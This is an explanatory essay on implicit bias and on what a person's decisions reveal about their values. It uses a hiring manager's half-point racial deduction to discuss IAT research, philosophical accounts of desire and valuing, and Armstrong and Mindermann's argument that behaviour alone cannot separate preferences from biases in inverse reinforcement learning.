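# Implicit bias and which features of a decision count when inferring a person's values

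## What does it mean for a feature to affect a decision, and what is implicit bias?

Implicit bias is an influence of group membership, such as race or sex, on a person's judgment or behaviour that the person does not intend and may not notice. The term comes from psychology, where researchers began building tests for implicit bias in the 1990s, and philosophers have since adopted the term. Implicit bias matters when inferring people's values from their behaviour, because people may not endorse their own biased decisions.

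Suppose a hiring manager says that race should not matter in hiring, but rates black applicants about half a point lower on a ten-point scale than white applicants with the same qualifications. The manager has no policy of marking anyone down and would deny doing it.

People who argue about such a case often confuse three questions: whether race affects the ratings, whether the manager wants it to, and whether it should. The first is about cause and effect, and an experiment can answer it without asking the manager anything. The second is about the manager's preferences, and the ratings are evidence of these only under further assumptions. The third is about ethics and law, and race counting in the ratings would not be right just because the manager wanted it to count. A manager may also want to favour white applicants but never do so for fear of a lawsuit.

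### Isolating the effect of one feature

A feature is any property of a case that could affect a decision about it, such as a test score, a postcode or race. Its weight is how much it moves the decision when everything else stays the same. Suppose the manager's ratings happen to follow this rule:

rating = 2 + 0.5 × (years of experience) + 0.03 × (test score) − 0.5 × (1 if the applicant is black, 0 if white)

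An applicant with six years of experience and a test score of 80 gets 7.4 if white and 6.9 if black. The half-point difference is the effect of race, since nothing else changed between the two sums. It equals the effect of one year of experience, so a black applicant needs one more year to get the same total as an otherwise identical white applicant.

Comparing the average ratings of black and white applicants would not isolate this effect. If the black applicants in the stack had two years' less experience on average, their average rating would be one point lower even if race had zero weight. US employment law has a separate term, disparate impact, for formally neutral practices that disadvantage one group. Gawronski, Ledgerwood and Eastwick (2022) point out in *Implicit Bias ≠ Bias on Implicit Measures* that such practices fall outside bias in the psychologist's sense, which they define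 as the effect of social category cues on behaviour.

Researchers usually hold everything else fixed by sending out résumés that are identical except for the name at the top. *Beliefs and biases* (Spaulding, 2021) describes this method alongside the laboratory tests. Strictly speaking, the name is only a cue to race or sex and may mislead about the actual person, but a manager reading a résumé also has only such cues from which to infer the applicant's race or sex.

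Only the file has to stay fixed, not the manager's impression of it, because race can affect the decision by changing that impression. Gawronski and colleagues describe two ways this happens. In biased interpretation, people read the same information differently. Participants in one experiment, for example, saw more hostility in a neutral facial expression when the face was black. In biased weighting, people give the same qualifications more or less importance depending on who has them. Norton, Vandello and Darley (2004) gave participants the applications of a man and a woman, one with more education and the other with more work experience. Participants preferred the man whichever advantage he had, and they cited that advantage as their reason. Each decision would have seemed justified on its own, so the weight on sex became visible only when the researchers swapped the two applicants' qualifications.

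A relevant feature is one that the decider wants to affect the decision, whether or not it does. Years of experience are relevant for the manager, who says that race is not. That statement is a stated preference, which is one that a person reports when asked. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from choices by assuming that the chooser is rational. An observer who made that assumption about the ratings would conclude that the manager likes white applicants enough to give up a year of experience for one. The ratings conflict with the manager's statement only if the observer assumes that the ratings reflect what the manager wants.

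### How the Implicit Association Test works

Psychologists began studying implicit bias because of a similar mismatch on a larger scale. By the 1980s, white Americans expressed much less hostility to black Americans in surveys than they once had, but wide racial inequality remained in housing, employment and health care. *The Science of Implicit Race Bias* (Morehouse and Banaji, 2024) recounts how this led researchers to look for measures that did not depend on what people were willing or able to report. The best known is the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz published in 1998.

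In the race version, faces of black and white people and words with a good or bad meaning ("love", "failure") appear on a screen one at a time. The participant sorts them with two keys, as quickly and accurately as possible. In one part of the test, white faces and good words share a key, and black faces and bad words share the other. In another part, black faces share a key with good words, and white faces with bad ones. Nobody asks the participant for an opinion about anyone. The test is based on the idea that people sort faster when the two things on a key are already linked in their minds.

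The score, called D, is the difference in average response time between the two pairings, divided by the standard deviation of response times across the test. If a participant averages 850 milliseconds when black and good share a key and 700 when white and good share a key, and the standard deviation is 300, then D = (850 − 700) / 300 = 0.5. Scores run from −2 to 2, and researchers treat scores between −0.15 and 0.15 as little or no bias.

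Morehouse and Banaji report results for 3.3 million Americans who took the race test online between 2007 and 2020. About 65 percent associated white with good more readily than black with good. Only 29 percent said they preferred white people, and 60 percent said they liked both groups equally. Scores and self-reports correlated at about .30, so people who report a preference tend to show one on the test, but the relationship is modest.

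### How well scores predict behaviour

A difference in sorting speed is very different from a hiring decision, and the main dispute about the test has been whether one predicts the other. Researchers usually measure this with the correlation r, which is 0 when scores carry no information about behaviour and 1 when they predict it perfectly. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in behaviour that goes along with variation in scores.

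Estimates of how well the Implicit Association Test (IAT) predicts behaviour have fallen over time. *Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test* (Greenwald, Poehlman and colleagues, 2009) pooled 122 research reports on many kinds of behaviour and found an average r of .274, or about 7.5 percent of the variation. Self-reports predicted behaviour better on average, at .361, but less well on socially sensitive topics. In the racial studies alone, the IAT's average was about .24. *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* (Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues, 2013) covered only race and ethnicity and found an average of about .14, or 2 percent. It concluded that the test "provides little insight into who will discriminate against whom". *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior* (Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues, 2018) pooled 217 reports with 36,071 participants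 and found an average of about .10, or 1 percent, for the standard IAT.

The first two figures differ partly because Greenwald's team left out outcomes that nobody had expected to correlate with IAT scores, while Oswald's team included them. Fuller (2021), in *Do Implicit Racial Biases Have Significant Discriminatory Effects?*, finds both choices defensible. Including these outcomes can lower the average by adding comparisons where no theory predicted a correlation. Excluding them means trusting researchers' reports of what they had expected, which they may have written after seeing the results.

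An average is a poor summary here because the correlations vary widely. Kurdi and colleagues estimated that 90 percent of true correlations lie between −.14 and .32. The few studies with the most favourable designs, such as those that measured treatment of both groups and used a test closely matched to the behaviour, averaged .37, while those with the least favourable designs averaged .02. The median study had 40 participants, too few to reliably detect a correlation below .43. Kurdi and colleagues, who included two of the test's leading proponents, wrote that many of the studies should never have been run.

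More recent work with much larger samples reaches similar results. *Relative effects of implicit and explicit attitudes on behavior* (2025), a meta-analysis of 1,108 studies, reports that implicit and explicit attitudes each have a small separate effect, and that the effect of explicit attitudes is larger. For *On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes* (2026), Axt, Connor and colleagues, a team that included both defenders and critics of the tests, gave 2,114 white Americans several indirect measures and a set of laboratory tasks on discrimination. Self-reported attitudes explained about 45 percent of the variation in discriminatory behaviour, after correction for measurement error, and the indirect measures explained about 2.5 percent more.

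Even that 2.5 percent is disputed. Replication Index's *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?* (2025), a blog critique of the same project, objects that the "implicit attitude" in its statistical model is based almost entirely on two near-identical versions of the IAT. People who are good at one version will be good at the other for reasons unrelated to race, and the model doesn't account for this overlap. When the critic allowed for it, a model with a single racial attitude, neither implicit nor explicit, fitted the data very well.

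Fuller notes that a correlation of .14 is about the same as the one between taking ibuprofen and headache relief, and argues that small effects can add up across many decisions. They can, but Gawronski and colleagues find no direct evidence for the assumptions needed to get from the small correlations to large social disparities, and they cite a 2019 meta-analysis in which changing people's scores did not generally change their behaviour. Correlations of .10 or .14 might be important across a whole labour market, but they provide almost no evidence about whether this hiring manager marks black applicants down, so one has to look at the ratings to find out.

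### Does "implicit" mean "unconscious"?

Greenwald and Banaji (1995) originally defined implicit attitudes in terms of "introspectively unidentified (or inaccurately identified) traces of past experience". The evidence that the IAT uncovers attitudes people don't know they have is weak, though much of the public interest in the test rests on this idea. In a series of studies reviewed by Gawronski and colleagues, Hahn, Judd, Hirsh and Blair (2014) asked participants to predict their own IAT results for several social groups before taking the tests. The typical participant's predictions correlated with their actual scores at around .65. Whether participants had taken an IAT before and how much the researchers explained about it made little difference, and people predicted their own scores better than other people's.

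Many test-takers are nonetheless surprised by their results. Hahn's team traced this to the labels in the test's feedback. Participants ranked their biases roughly correctly, but the feedback used different thresholds for "slight" and "strong" preferences than they did. Spaulding is more cautious about the finding, since people who can work out their biases when asked to predict a score may still not be directly aware of them.

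People can know their attitudes without knowing how those attitudes affect their behaviour. The manager might correctly predict a pro-white IAT score without realising that it has anything to do with the half point. Gawronski and colleagues therefore want to reserve "implicit bias" for behaviour that a social category influences without the person's awareness, and to stop treating test scores as a measure of it. On their account, studies of biased behaviour have rarely checked whether participants noticed the influence. Asking participants is not enough, because they may notice it and not admit it. Other psychologists use "implicit" more broadly, for effects that are unintended or hard to control even when the person is aware of them. The broader use suits questions about values better, because a manager who knowingly feels uneasy at a black applicant's name and fails to keep that unease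 out of the rating has still not chosen to let race count.

Reis-Dennis and Yao, in *‘I Love Women’*, raise the possibility that many supposed egalitarians are simply prejudiced. Researchers usually measure explicit attitudes by asking how warmly people feel towards each group, or which group they prefer. Reis-Dennis and Yao imagine a man, Jones, who believes that God made black people inferior but also that God loves everyone, and who sincerely gives both races ten out of ten for warmth. Standard surveys would class Jones as an egalitarian with an implicit bias. A mismatch between a survey answer and a test score therefore cannot by itself establish that someone acts against their own values, though the objection does not show that most people with pro-white scores resemble Jones.

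None of this depends on the IAT being a good test. Even if its scores predicted nothing, the manager would still rate matched applicants differently by race and would still say that race should not count. Those two observations are enough to raise the problem. The ratings would be the same whether the half point is a slip that the manager would want to correct or, as with Jones, expresses a view that the manager holds but that nobody has asked about in the right words.

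## How does having a preference differ from acting on it?

A judge may dislike a defendant but keep that dislike out of the decision and pass the sentence that a likeable defendant would get. The hiring manager may do the opposite and act on a bias without wanting to. An observer who infers preferences directly from decisions will wrongly conclude that the judge has no feelings about the defendant and that the manager wants white colleagues.

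### Keeping a preference out of a decision

The judge is acting on what the legal philosopher Joseph Raz called an exclusionary reason in *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975). People weigh ordinary reasons for and against an action, but an exclusionary reason is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. In one of Raz's examples, Colin promises his wife to decide about their son's education only on the basis of the son's interests. If he chose a fee-paying school, he could not leave his job to write a book. His wish to write the book is as strong as ever, and in most decisions it would be a good reason, but because of the promise he is not to act on it in this one.

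Excluding a reason is different from outweighing it. Suppose a second manager knows that they would prefer an all-white office, and that this preference adds 0.5 points to a white applicant's score. The manager could offset it with a concern for fairness that subtracts 0.4 points. A white applicant whose qualifications earn 6.8 then gets 6.8 + 0.5 − 0.4 = 6.9, and loses to a black applicant on 7.0. But a white applicant whose qualifications earn 6.95 gets 7.05 and wins, so race still decides close cases. A manager who excludes the preference compares 6.95 with 7.0 and hires the black applicant. Someone who would like to favour white applicants but fears a lawsuit is also only weighing the preference, because race would start to count as soon as the fear went away, whereas the judge would pass the same sentence even if nobody were watching.

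Some legal philosophers doubt that excluding a consideration differs in kind from giving it less weight. Stephen Perry argued that people can have reasons to give a consideration more or less weight than they otherwise would, and that exclusion is the extreme case where the weight is zero. The dispute matters little for inferring values, because on both views the judge dislikes the defendant but gives that dislike no weight in sentencing. The judge has one preference about the defendant and another about what should count in sentencing, and only the second determines whether likeability is a relevant feature.

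Excluding a reason, in Raz's sense, means not acting on it, so the judge can stay fully aware of the dislike. That awareness probably helps, because the judge can then ask what sentence a more pleasant person would get. The hiring manager also claims to have excluded race, but is not aware of any wish that needs resisting. To the manager, the half point feels like a slightly lower opinion of the application. On Raz's account, the manager is failing to keep a commitment, but that leaves open whether the half point is something the manager wants.

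### Acting on a desire one does not want to act on

Harry Frankfurt, in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), compared two drug addicts who both want the drug and take it. The willing addict is content to act on this desire, while the unwilling addict wants not to act on it but does anyway. Frankfurt called the wish to act, or not to act, on a particular desire a second-order volition. The unwilling addict acts on a desire he has but does not identify with, though his behaviour looks the same as the willing addict's on any occasion when both take the drug.

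The manager resembles the unwilling addict, with two differences. First, the addict knows about his craving, whereas the manager doesn't know that race is affecting the ratings and so cannot have formed a wish about that particular influence. But the manager does have a general wish that race not affect ratings, which covers the half point whatever is producing it. Second, there may be no desire for the manager to disown. A black applicant's name might dampen the manager's enthusiasm without the manager wanting white colleagues in any sense. In either case, Frankfurt's account implies that the half point is not something the manager wants to act on.

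Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that a second-order volition is only another desire. If the addict's craving needs approval from a higher desire before it counts as his own, the higher desire would seem to need approval too, and so on without end. Frankfurt replied that the series stops when a person commits to a desire wholeheartedly and has no further conflict about it. Watson instead dropped the levels and distinguished desiring something from valuing it, which means judging it worth doing. He described a squash player who, during a humiliating defeat, wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. The player sees no value in hitting him, not even some small value outweighed by the consequences.

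On Watson's account the half point is also a desire, or something like one, without a value behind it, because the manager sees no merit in being white. But if asked about a particular black applicant, the manager will say that this person deserves 6.9, which is a sincere judgement about merit that race has already affected. So race influences the manager's judgements of individual applicants even though the manager's general values exclude it, and an observer cannot tell from Watson's distinction alone which to go by.

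David Lewis's *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989) instead defines valuing something as desiring to desire it. An addict who desires a high but hates having that desire does not value the high. The manager presumably does not want to prefer white applicants, so Lewis's definition leads to the same conclusion as Frankfurt's.

The two accounts give different answers about the judge. Suppose the defendant is cruel, and the judge is glad to be a person who hates cruelty and wants to see it punished harshly. On Lewis's definition, the judge values harsh punishment for this defendant, yet the judge does not want this desire to affect the sentence. Frankfurt described a similar case, in which a doctor wants to crave a drug so that he can understand his patients, but does not want to act on the craving. Lewis's definition could handle the doctor if it required people to want the desire for its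 own sake. This change would not help with the judge, who may want to hate cruelty for no further reason. To find out which features someone wants to count in a decision, it is therefore better to ask which desires they want to act on in that decision than which desires they are happy to have.

### When a bias shapes the reasoning itself

Watson's squash player can tell his urge from his judgement, but *Hijacking Reason* (Murray, 2017), a philosophy dissertation, is about people who cannot. Murray distinguishes four ways an automatic reaction can affect what someone does. The person may notice the reaction and accept it as advice, as when someone with no other preference moves to the state that feels more appealing. The reaction may override the person's better judgement, as a fear of glass floors can in someone who knows the floor is safe. It may determine what the person does before they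 have thought about it. Or it may change the reasoning that then produces the decision, which Murray calls hijacking.

The experiment by Norton and colleagues, in which participants cited whichever advantage the male applicant had, fits this description, and Murray collects others like it. Uhlmann and Cohen (2005) asked people to assess candidates for police chief. Male participants thought formal education was more important when a male candidate had it than when a female candidate did. Female participants showed the reverse bias when the job was professor of women's studies: they thought a record of activism was more important if the candidate who had it was a woman.

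A simpler explanation of such results is that people pick a favourite first and find reasons afterwards. Murray cites a 2015 study by Chaxel as evidence against this. Participants recommended professors for a bonus, and their scores on the Implicit Association Test (IAT) were related to their recommendations through the importance they gave to teaching, research and service. Once Chaxel controlled for that importance, the scores had no significant further effect. Bias would produce this result if it works by changing people's reasoning, but the study is not conclusive, because people who had already chosen a favourite might also say they gave more importance to whatever supported their choice.

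Murray thinks hijacking reduces a person's control over a decision because it makes the decision depend less on what the person values. Suppose the manager came to care twice as much about experience. If the half point is a flat deduction, the ratings would change to reflect the new view and the deduction would stay the same, so most of each rating would still follow from the manager's values. Suppose instead that the manager stresses experience when the white applicant has more experience, and test scores when the white applicant has higher scores. A change in the manager's considered view of experience would then make little difference to who gets the job. On Murray's account, this manager has less control than the one with the flat deduction, even though both would explain their decisions equally sincerely.

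One of Murray's main examples supports this less well than it first seems to. Hodson, Dovidio and Gaertner (2002) had participants recommend black and white applicants for college, some of whom had good grades but poor test scores, or the reverse. Participants who scored higher on a prejudice questionnaire ranked whichever credential the black applicant lacked as the more important one. Those who scored lower did not, and they recommended black applicants more strongly than white ones. The questionnaire asked openly about attitudes to black people. Murray reports the researchers' argument that it probably tracks implicit bias too, but people who express more prejudice when asked are doubtful examples of a bias taking over someone's reasoning against their values, since some of them may have been acting on their values.

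### Do avowed principles show what someone cares about?

So far the manager's statement that race should not matter has served as the best evidence of what the manager wants. In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), Nomy Arpaly argued against giving such statements this authority. Her best-known example is Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, who travels along the Mississippi with Jim, a man escaping from slavery. Huck believes that helping Jim is theft and a sin, so he writes a letter telling Jim's owner where to find him. Then he remembers their time on the river and tears the letter up, expecting to go to hell. By his own principles this is weakness. Arpaly thinks he deserves praise because he has come to see Jim as a person and is responding to that, whatever he believes about his duty. She ranks him above someone who is "liberal in conviction but not in deed".

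The manager could be that counterpart. If Huck's deeds show what he cares about better than his principles do, perhaps the half point shows what the manager cares about, and "race should not matter" is something the manager learned to repeat. Reis-Dennis and Yao's example of Jones, who has warm feelings and racist beliefs, raised doubts about whether researchers had asked the right question. Arpaly's point is more general because it would apply even to a manager who had answered every question sincerely.

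The inference from Huck to the manager is weaker than it looks, though. Readers believe Huck cares about Jim because he spent weeks as Jim's companion and lied to save him from capture, as well as because he tore up the letter. To conclude that the manager cares about race, we would similarly need other behavior that makes sense only if the manager does. The half point in the ratings could come from caring about race, but it could also come from an association the manager has absorbed and would be glad to lose.

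Arpaly says that a motive has to be deep to earn much credit, and she measures depth by how reliably the motive would win against others. Murray thinks this is not enough. In an example Arpaly herself uses, someone wakes up with an overpowering desire to kill the Canadian Minister of Sports. That desire might beat every other motive yet have nothing to do with anything else in the person's mind. Murray concludes that a motive is a person's own to the extent that it fits with their other attachments.

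This leads Murray to an exception to the hijacking argument. Most implicit attitudes are bare associations, such as one between black people and danger, but some tie things to a person's sense of self. Murray calls these implicit self-associations and argues that they work like values because they affect what the person experiences as a gain or a loss. Murray imagines two versions of a police officer who sincerely believes in equality but shoots someone because of an implicit racial bias. In one version, the bias has no connection with how the officer feels about himself. In the other, his self-worth depends on it, so acting on it makes him feel superior. Murray considers the second officer much more blameworthy. On this view, Huck similarly deserves credit because Jim's fortunes have become bound up with his own.

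Some experiments do connect bias with self-worth. Fein and Spencer (1997) told some participants that they had done badly on an intelligence test, and these participants then attributed more stereotypical traits to a gay man. Expressing the stereotype restored their self-esteem. Murray's claim that such attachments form a coherent outlook has weaker support. It draws partly on reports that people favour places and jobs whose names resemble their own, and in 2011 Uri Simonsohn traced those results mostly to other causes, such as some names being more common in certain regions and generations. The claim also faces a philosophical objection, since an unwilling addict may feel wonderful after taking the drug and still want to be rid of the craving. Murray could answer that self-worth goes deeper than pleasure, but a manager might also want to be rid of a need to feel superior.

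If Murray is right, two managers with the same half-point bias, the same principles and the same sincerity could differ in whether the bias is part of their values. Frankfurt and Watson would treat them alike. Murray would say that a manager whose self-worth depends on the bias partly values what it does, but is still less responsible than someone whose explicit values don't conflict with it.

Every account that relies on what people approve of in themselves faces a further problem, because their approval can be biased too. Suppose a manager feels drawn to a female applicant's work but suppresses the feeling as sentimental, having absorbed the idea that enthusiasm for women's work is usually sentiment. The manager's second-order volition against the feeling comes from a bias. Requiring the volition to be wholehearted doesn't solve the problem, since people can be wholeheartedly biased. One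 can reply that Frankfurt was trying to identify which desires are a person's own, which can include bad ones. That reply is fair if the manager would stand by the idea about sentiment, but if the manager would reject the idea on noticing it, inferring the manager's wishes from the volition gets them wrong. Some philosophers therefore look to what people would want if they were better informed.

### Noise, error, bias and prejudice

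Stuart Armstrong, who researches how an AI could learn what people want by observing them, proposed a classification that separates preferences from things that only look like preferences. His main example is a pilot steering a rocket to a space station, but the categories also apply to the manager.

| Term | Armstrong's definition | What it would look like in the manager |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The person selects an action and a different one comes out | The manager means to type 7.4 and types 6.9 |
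| Error | The person selects the wrong action | The manager misreads a test score and gives too low a rating |
| Bias | The person follows the wrong plan | The manager wrongly believes that black applicants with the same record will leave the job sooner |
| Prejudice | The person has a preference that they would not agree with if they became conscious of it | The manager learns of the half point and wants it gone |
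| Known prejudice | The person knows about a prejudice but cannot correct it | The manager has seen the figures, and the next batch shows the same half point |
| Preference | Armstrong leaves this undefined | The manager learns of the half point and stands by it |

Noise and error can't explain a deduction that keeps falling on the same group, so it has to be one of the other four. Typing slips and misread scores would affect white applicants as often as black ones and would roughly cancel out over many ratings. Armstrong adds that people usually try to undo an error once they see it.

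"Bias" has a narrower meaning in this scheme than in "implicit bias". It means that the person has the right goal but pursues it badly, like a pilot who wants to dock but is overconfident about the controls. If the half point comes from a false belief about who leaves, then the manager wants staff who stay, and correcting the belief should remove the deduction. "Prejudice" also differs from its everyday meaning. A committed racist who knows exactly what he is doing has no prejudice in Armstrong's sense, only a preference. The classification depends on whether the person would accept an influence, not on whether the influence is right.

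From what the manager has said, the half point is most likely a prejudice. But the definition depends on what the manager would say after becoming conscious of it, and hijacking makes it unclear what becoming conscious of it involves. If shown one file, the manager will point to thin experience and see nothing to reject. The manager would notice the effect of race only by comparing many matched files. Armstrong suggests testing for prejudice without confronting anyone, by seeing whether people want the information when they are planning a decision.

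People who know about their own prejudices compensate for them, which makes the prejudices harder to infer from behavior. Armstrong imagines a pilot who flies faster whenever Wagner is playing, dislikes this about himself, and so refuses to have Wagner on board. An observer might wrongly conclude that the pilot dislikes the music and enjoys speed when he hears it. Similarly, a manager who knew that prejudice lowered their ratings of black applicants by half a point might add half a point to each of those ratings. The final ratings would then show no effect of race, and an observer would miss both the prejudice and the effort to correct it.

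### How people say they should and would react

Many people, when asked, report prejudices they know they have. Devine, Monteith and colleagues (1991) asked participants how they should react in a series of everyday situations and then how they actually would. The situations involved black people in the first study and gay men in the second. For example, participants rated whether they should feel uncomfortable if a black person sat next to them on a bus, and later whether they would. Many said they would react worse than they should. Participants then described how they felt about any gap between the two answers.

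People who rated themselves low in prejudice felt what the researchers called compunction, meaning guilt, self-criticism and anger at themselves. Those who rated themselves high in prejudice felt only a general discomfort. The guilt suggests that a person wants not to act on the reaction, as Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants not to act on his craving.

Gill and Andreychik (2007), in *Explanation and Intergroup Emotion*, repeated the questions about black people with white students at an American university. This time 42 percent said they would react worse than they should, 41 percent reported no gap, and 17 percent said they would react better than they should. On a scale from 1 to 7, where higher numbers meant more prejudiced reactions, the average was 1.77 for "should" and 2.32 for "would". Those averages leave out the 17 percent, which makes the gap look larger than it was in the whole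 group. Students with larger gaps felt more compunction, but average compunction was low, at 2.28 out of 7, as one would expect with so many reporting no gap.

The same study offers some evidence on whether the guilt reflects people's own standards or a fear of disapproval. Students who wanted to appear unprejudiced because of what others might think felt no more guilt over a given gap than other students. Among those who said avoiding prejudice was personally important to them, students with a larger gap felt more guilt, though this became clear only after the researchers controlled for general discomfort.

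People's predictions about themselves could be wrong. In *Proneness to Prejudiced Responses* (1998), Monteith and Voils found that the gaps people reported were stable. To test these reports against behaviour, they had low-prejudice participants rate jokes about black people. Those with larger gaps liked the jokes more when they were distracted than when they could concentrate. This fits the idea that these people have a reaction they normally hold back, and that they had described it accurately.

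The unguarded reaction may be the real attitude, and the effort to hold it back may be politeness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicit Bias* (2015) describes Russell Fazio's model, in which people have a single attitude to a group. This attitude guides their behaviour when they lack the time or motivation to deliberate, and one might call it their true attitude. Devine, in *Breaking the Prejudice Habit*, rejects the assumption that unthinking reactions are more trustworthy. She compares prejudice to a habit, because people learn stereotypes early and the stereotypes keep coming to mind after they have decided to reject them. She also points out that someone who avoids eye contact with a black person may dislike black people or may be anxious about making a bad impression, and the behaviour alone does not show which.

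The distraction experiments don't distinguish between these views, because both predict that people will show more bias when they have less capacity to think. The disagreement is about what to call a preference. Devine's view seems the better guide to which features a person wants to count, since a fast reaction can show that a feature influences someone without showing that they want it to.

Two experiments complicate the link between prejudice and the gap between how people think they should act and how they say they would act. Sheppard (1995), in *The Effects of Incidental and Integral Affect upon the Expression of Prejudice*, used a modified version of the questions to ask about both gay and straight men. In both experiments, participants reported a larger gap for straight men than for gay men, and the gaps they perceived were not associated with guilt. People apparently fall short of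 their own standards with many kinds of people. The gap therefore doesn't measure how much weight people give to group membership unless researchers ask the same questions about another group and compare the answers.

The other complication is that people can feel guilty about something they stand by. In a second experiment, Gill and Andreychik asked 120 white students whether they might avoid a group of black male teenagers in a bad neighbourhood, and 107 said yes. On scales from 1 to 6, these students rated the avoidance 4.40 on average for being rational and 2.75 for being just, and their compunction averaged 3.43. Many of them seem to have thought that letting race count here was sensible but unfair. Guilt shows that an act conflicts with something the person cares about, but the person may still choose the act on balance.

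All these methods also depend on people knowing how they react. Gaertner and Dovidio's rival theory of aversive racism says that people often do not know, because they hide the bias from themselves behind a reason unrelated to race. Hack (1993), in *Two Models of the Manifestation of Racial Ambivalence in White College Students*, tested this by including such a reason in the situations described to some participants. The theory predicted that these participants would react worse to black people and be less aware of their gaps. The results did not support this, and neither did those of a second experiment, in which students reported their reactions after meeting a black or white person. But the students were describing their own behaviour, so a bias they hid from themselves would not have shown up. With such a bias, the hiring manager would say that race should not affect the ratings and would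 not, and so would report no gap.

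## What can a person's choices show about which features they want to count?

An observer who knew either what the hiring manager wants or exactly how the manager goes wrong could infer the other from the ratings. Someone who has only the ratings must infer both at once, and Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even a complete record of behaviour is not enough to do this. Their paper is about inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which an AI system watches people act and infers what they are trying to achieve.

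### Different managers behind the same ratings

Armstrong and Mindermann split a person into two parts. The reward, R, is a function that gives every possible action a number, which is higher the more the person wants what the action achieves. The planner, p, is the process that turns those wants into actions, with all its biases and mistakes. Together they produce the policy, π, which specifies what the person does in every possible situation:

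π = p(R)

The observer can see π and wants to know R, but does not know p. For example, a black applicant's experience and test score might earn 7.4 under the manager's formula, but the manager gives the applicant 6.9. At least four different kinds of manager would give that rating.

| Manager | What the manager wants (R) | How the manager decides (p) | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, wants race to count | A rating as close as possible to what the qualifications earn, less half a point if the applicant is black | Picks the rating that R ranks highest | 6.9 |
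| Biased, wants race ignored | A rating as close as possible to what the qualifications earn | Arrives at 7.4, then drifts down half a point because the applicant is black | 6.9 |
| Perverse | A rating as far as possible from 6.9 | Picks the rating that R ranks lowest | 6.9 |
| Indifferent | Nothing, since every rating is equally good | Follows the formula by rote | 6.9 |

The perverse manager is the rational one with the signs of both the planner and the reward reversed. For any planner p, one can define an opposite planner, −p, which treats each reward the way p would treat its negative. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R), so both pairs produce the same behaviour. Every explanation of someone's behaviour therefore has an alternative that fits equally well, in which the person wants exactly the opposite and pursues it in exactly the wrong way. The ratings are no evidence against this explanation of the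 manager, although nobody would believe it.

In general, any reward R fits any behaviour π, because there is a planner that ignores R and outputs π. Observing the manager therefore rules out no reward until the observer assumes something about the planner.

The difference matters if an AI system takes over the ratings and tries to give the manager what they want. It should keep the deduction for the rational manager, drop it for the biased one, and, for the perverse one, give ratings as far from the usual ones as it can. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that whatever the system does, there is some reward it cannot rule out under which its loss is at least half the largest loss possible.

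Watching the manager for longer would not help, because the proof assumes that the observer already knows the full policy π, including what the manager would do in experiments that nobody has run. The policy also covers what the manager says, because speaking is an action. A rational manager who wants race to count but also wants to keep the job would still say that race should not matter.

Many practical methods assume that people choose what they want, apart from random errors. This assumption works badly for a bias, which consistently shifts choices in one direction. Suppose each of the manager's ratings includes a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. Over 100 matched pairs of applicants, the average gap between black and white applicants would have a standard error of about 0.07, so chance could not plausibly explain a gap of half a point. A method that allowed only for random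 error would infer that the manager wants race to count.

### Why the simplest explanation does not settle it

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output.

The rational manager and the biased manager are about equally simple by this measure. The half-point deduction appears once in each description, in R for the rational manager and in p for the biased one, and moving it between R and p doesn't shorten the program. The perverse manager's description needs only a couple of extra minus signs.

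The indifferent manager has close to the simplest possible description. Applying a planner to its reward produces π, so a program that describes both cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for π itself. The indifferent manager's description is just π with an empty reward attached. A manager whose only wish is to do whatever π specifies is almost as simple.

Requiring only the reward or only the planner to be simple does not help. The simplest reward is empty, which would mean that the manager wants nothing. The simplest planner always chooses the action with the highest reward, which would mean that everything the manager does is what the manager wants. Revealed preference rests on this second assumption, which makes race a relevant feature for the manager without any further evidence.

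Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true explanation of a person's behaviour is more complex than these empty ones, so Occam's razor would favour the wrong answer. A full account of someone's biases has to specify how large each one is in every situation. For example, irrelevant numbers can affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, and a person can change theirs after hearing an argument. A reasonable account of the manager would therefore include many details that their behaviour does not determine.

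This part is a conjecture. If people consist of something like goals and a planning process, their true goals and planning process, however complicated, might be the shortest way to produce their behaviour. The argument may also prove too much, since a single "law" that lists everything that happens could describe the history of the universe, and physicists do not give up on simple laws for that reason.

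But physicists use laws and starting conditions together to make predictions, so two minus signs that cancel would not affect the predictions. An AI system meant to help the manager uses only the reward, not the planner, so the sign of the reward matters a great deal. The problem of the perverse manager therefore remains even if the conjecture is false. We would also still have to choose between the rational manager and the biased one, who differ only in where the half point goes.

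Armstrong later gave a shorter argument based on information. Biases and preferences together determine behaviour, but different combinations of them can produce the same behaviour, so they contain information that behaviour lacks. Picking out one of the four managers in the table takes two bits, or the answers to two yes-or-no questions, and we can't get either answer from the ratings. A rule such as "choose the shortest program" might supply the answers, but nothing in the manager's behaviour shows that it is the right rule. The missing information has to come from assumptions about what counts as a preference or a bias. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and no observation of behaviour can supply them.

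### Anchoring and taste

People judge each other's biases all the time and often agree, so they must already share some normative assumptions. Armstrong's blog post *Three anchorings* compares three cases in which changing one detail changes the price someone will pay for chocolates. In experiments on anchoring, people first consider an irrelevant number, such as the last two digits of their social security number, and then name a price closer to it. Almost everyone calls this a bias, and nobody suggests that people enjoy naming prices close to numbers they have just heard. People would probably also pay less to a rude seller, and Armstrong expects some disagreement about whether that is a bias. Paying more for chocolates that taste better is clearly a preference.

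Armstrong proposes that people tell such cases apart using a shared picture of how minds work. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have decided from his confident manner that he has the better hand. These opposite aims lead to the same call. Her reasoning would show which aim she has, because she calls when she thinks her chance of winning is above a half if she wants money, and below a half if she wants to flatter Bob.

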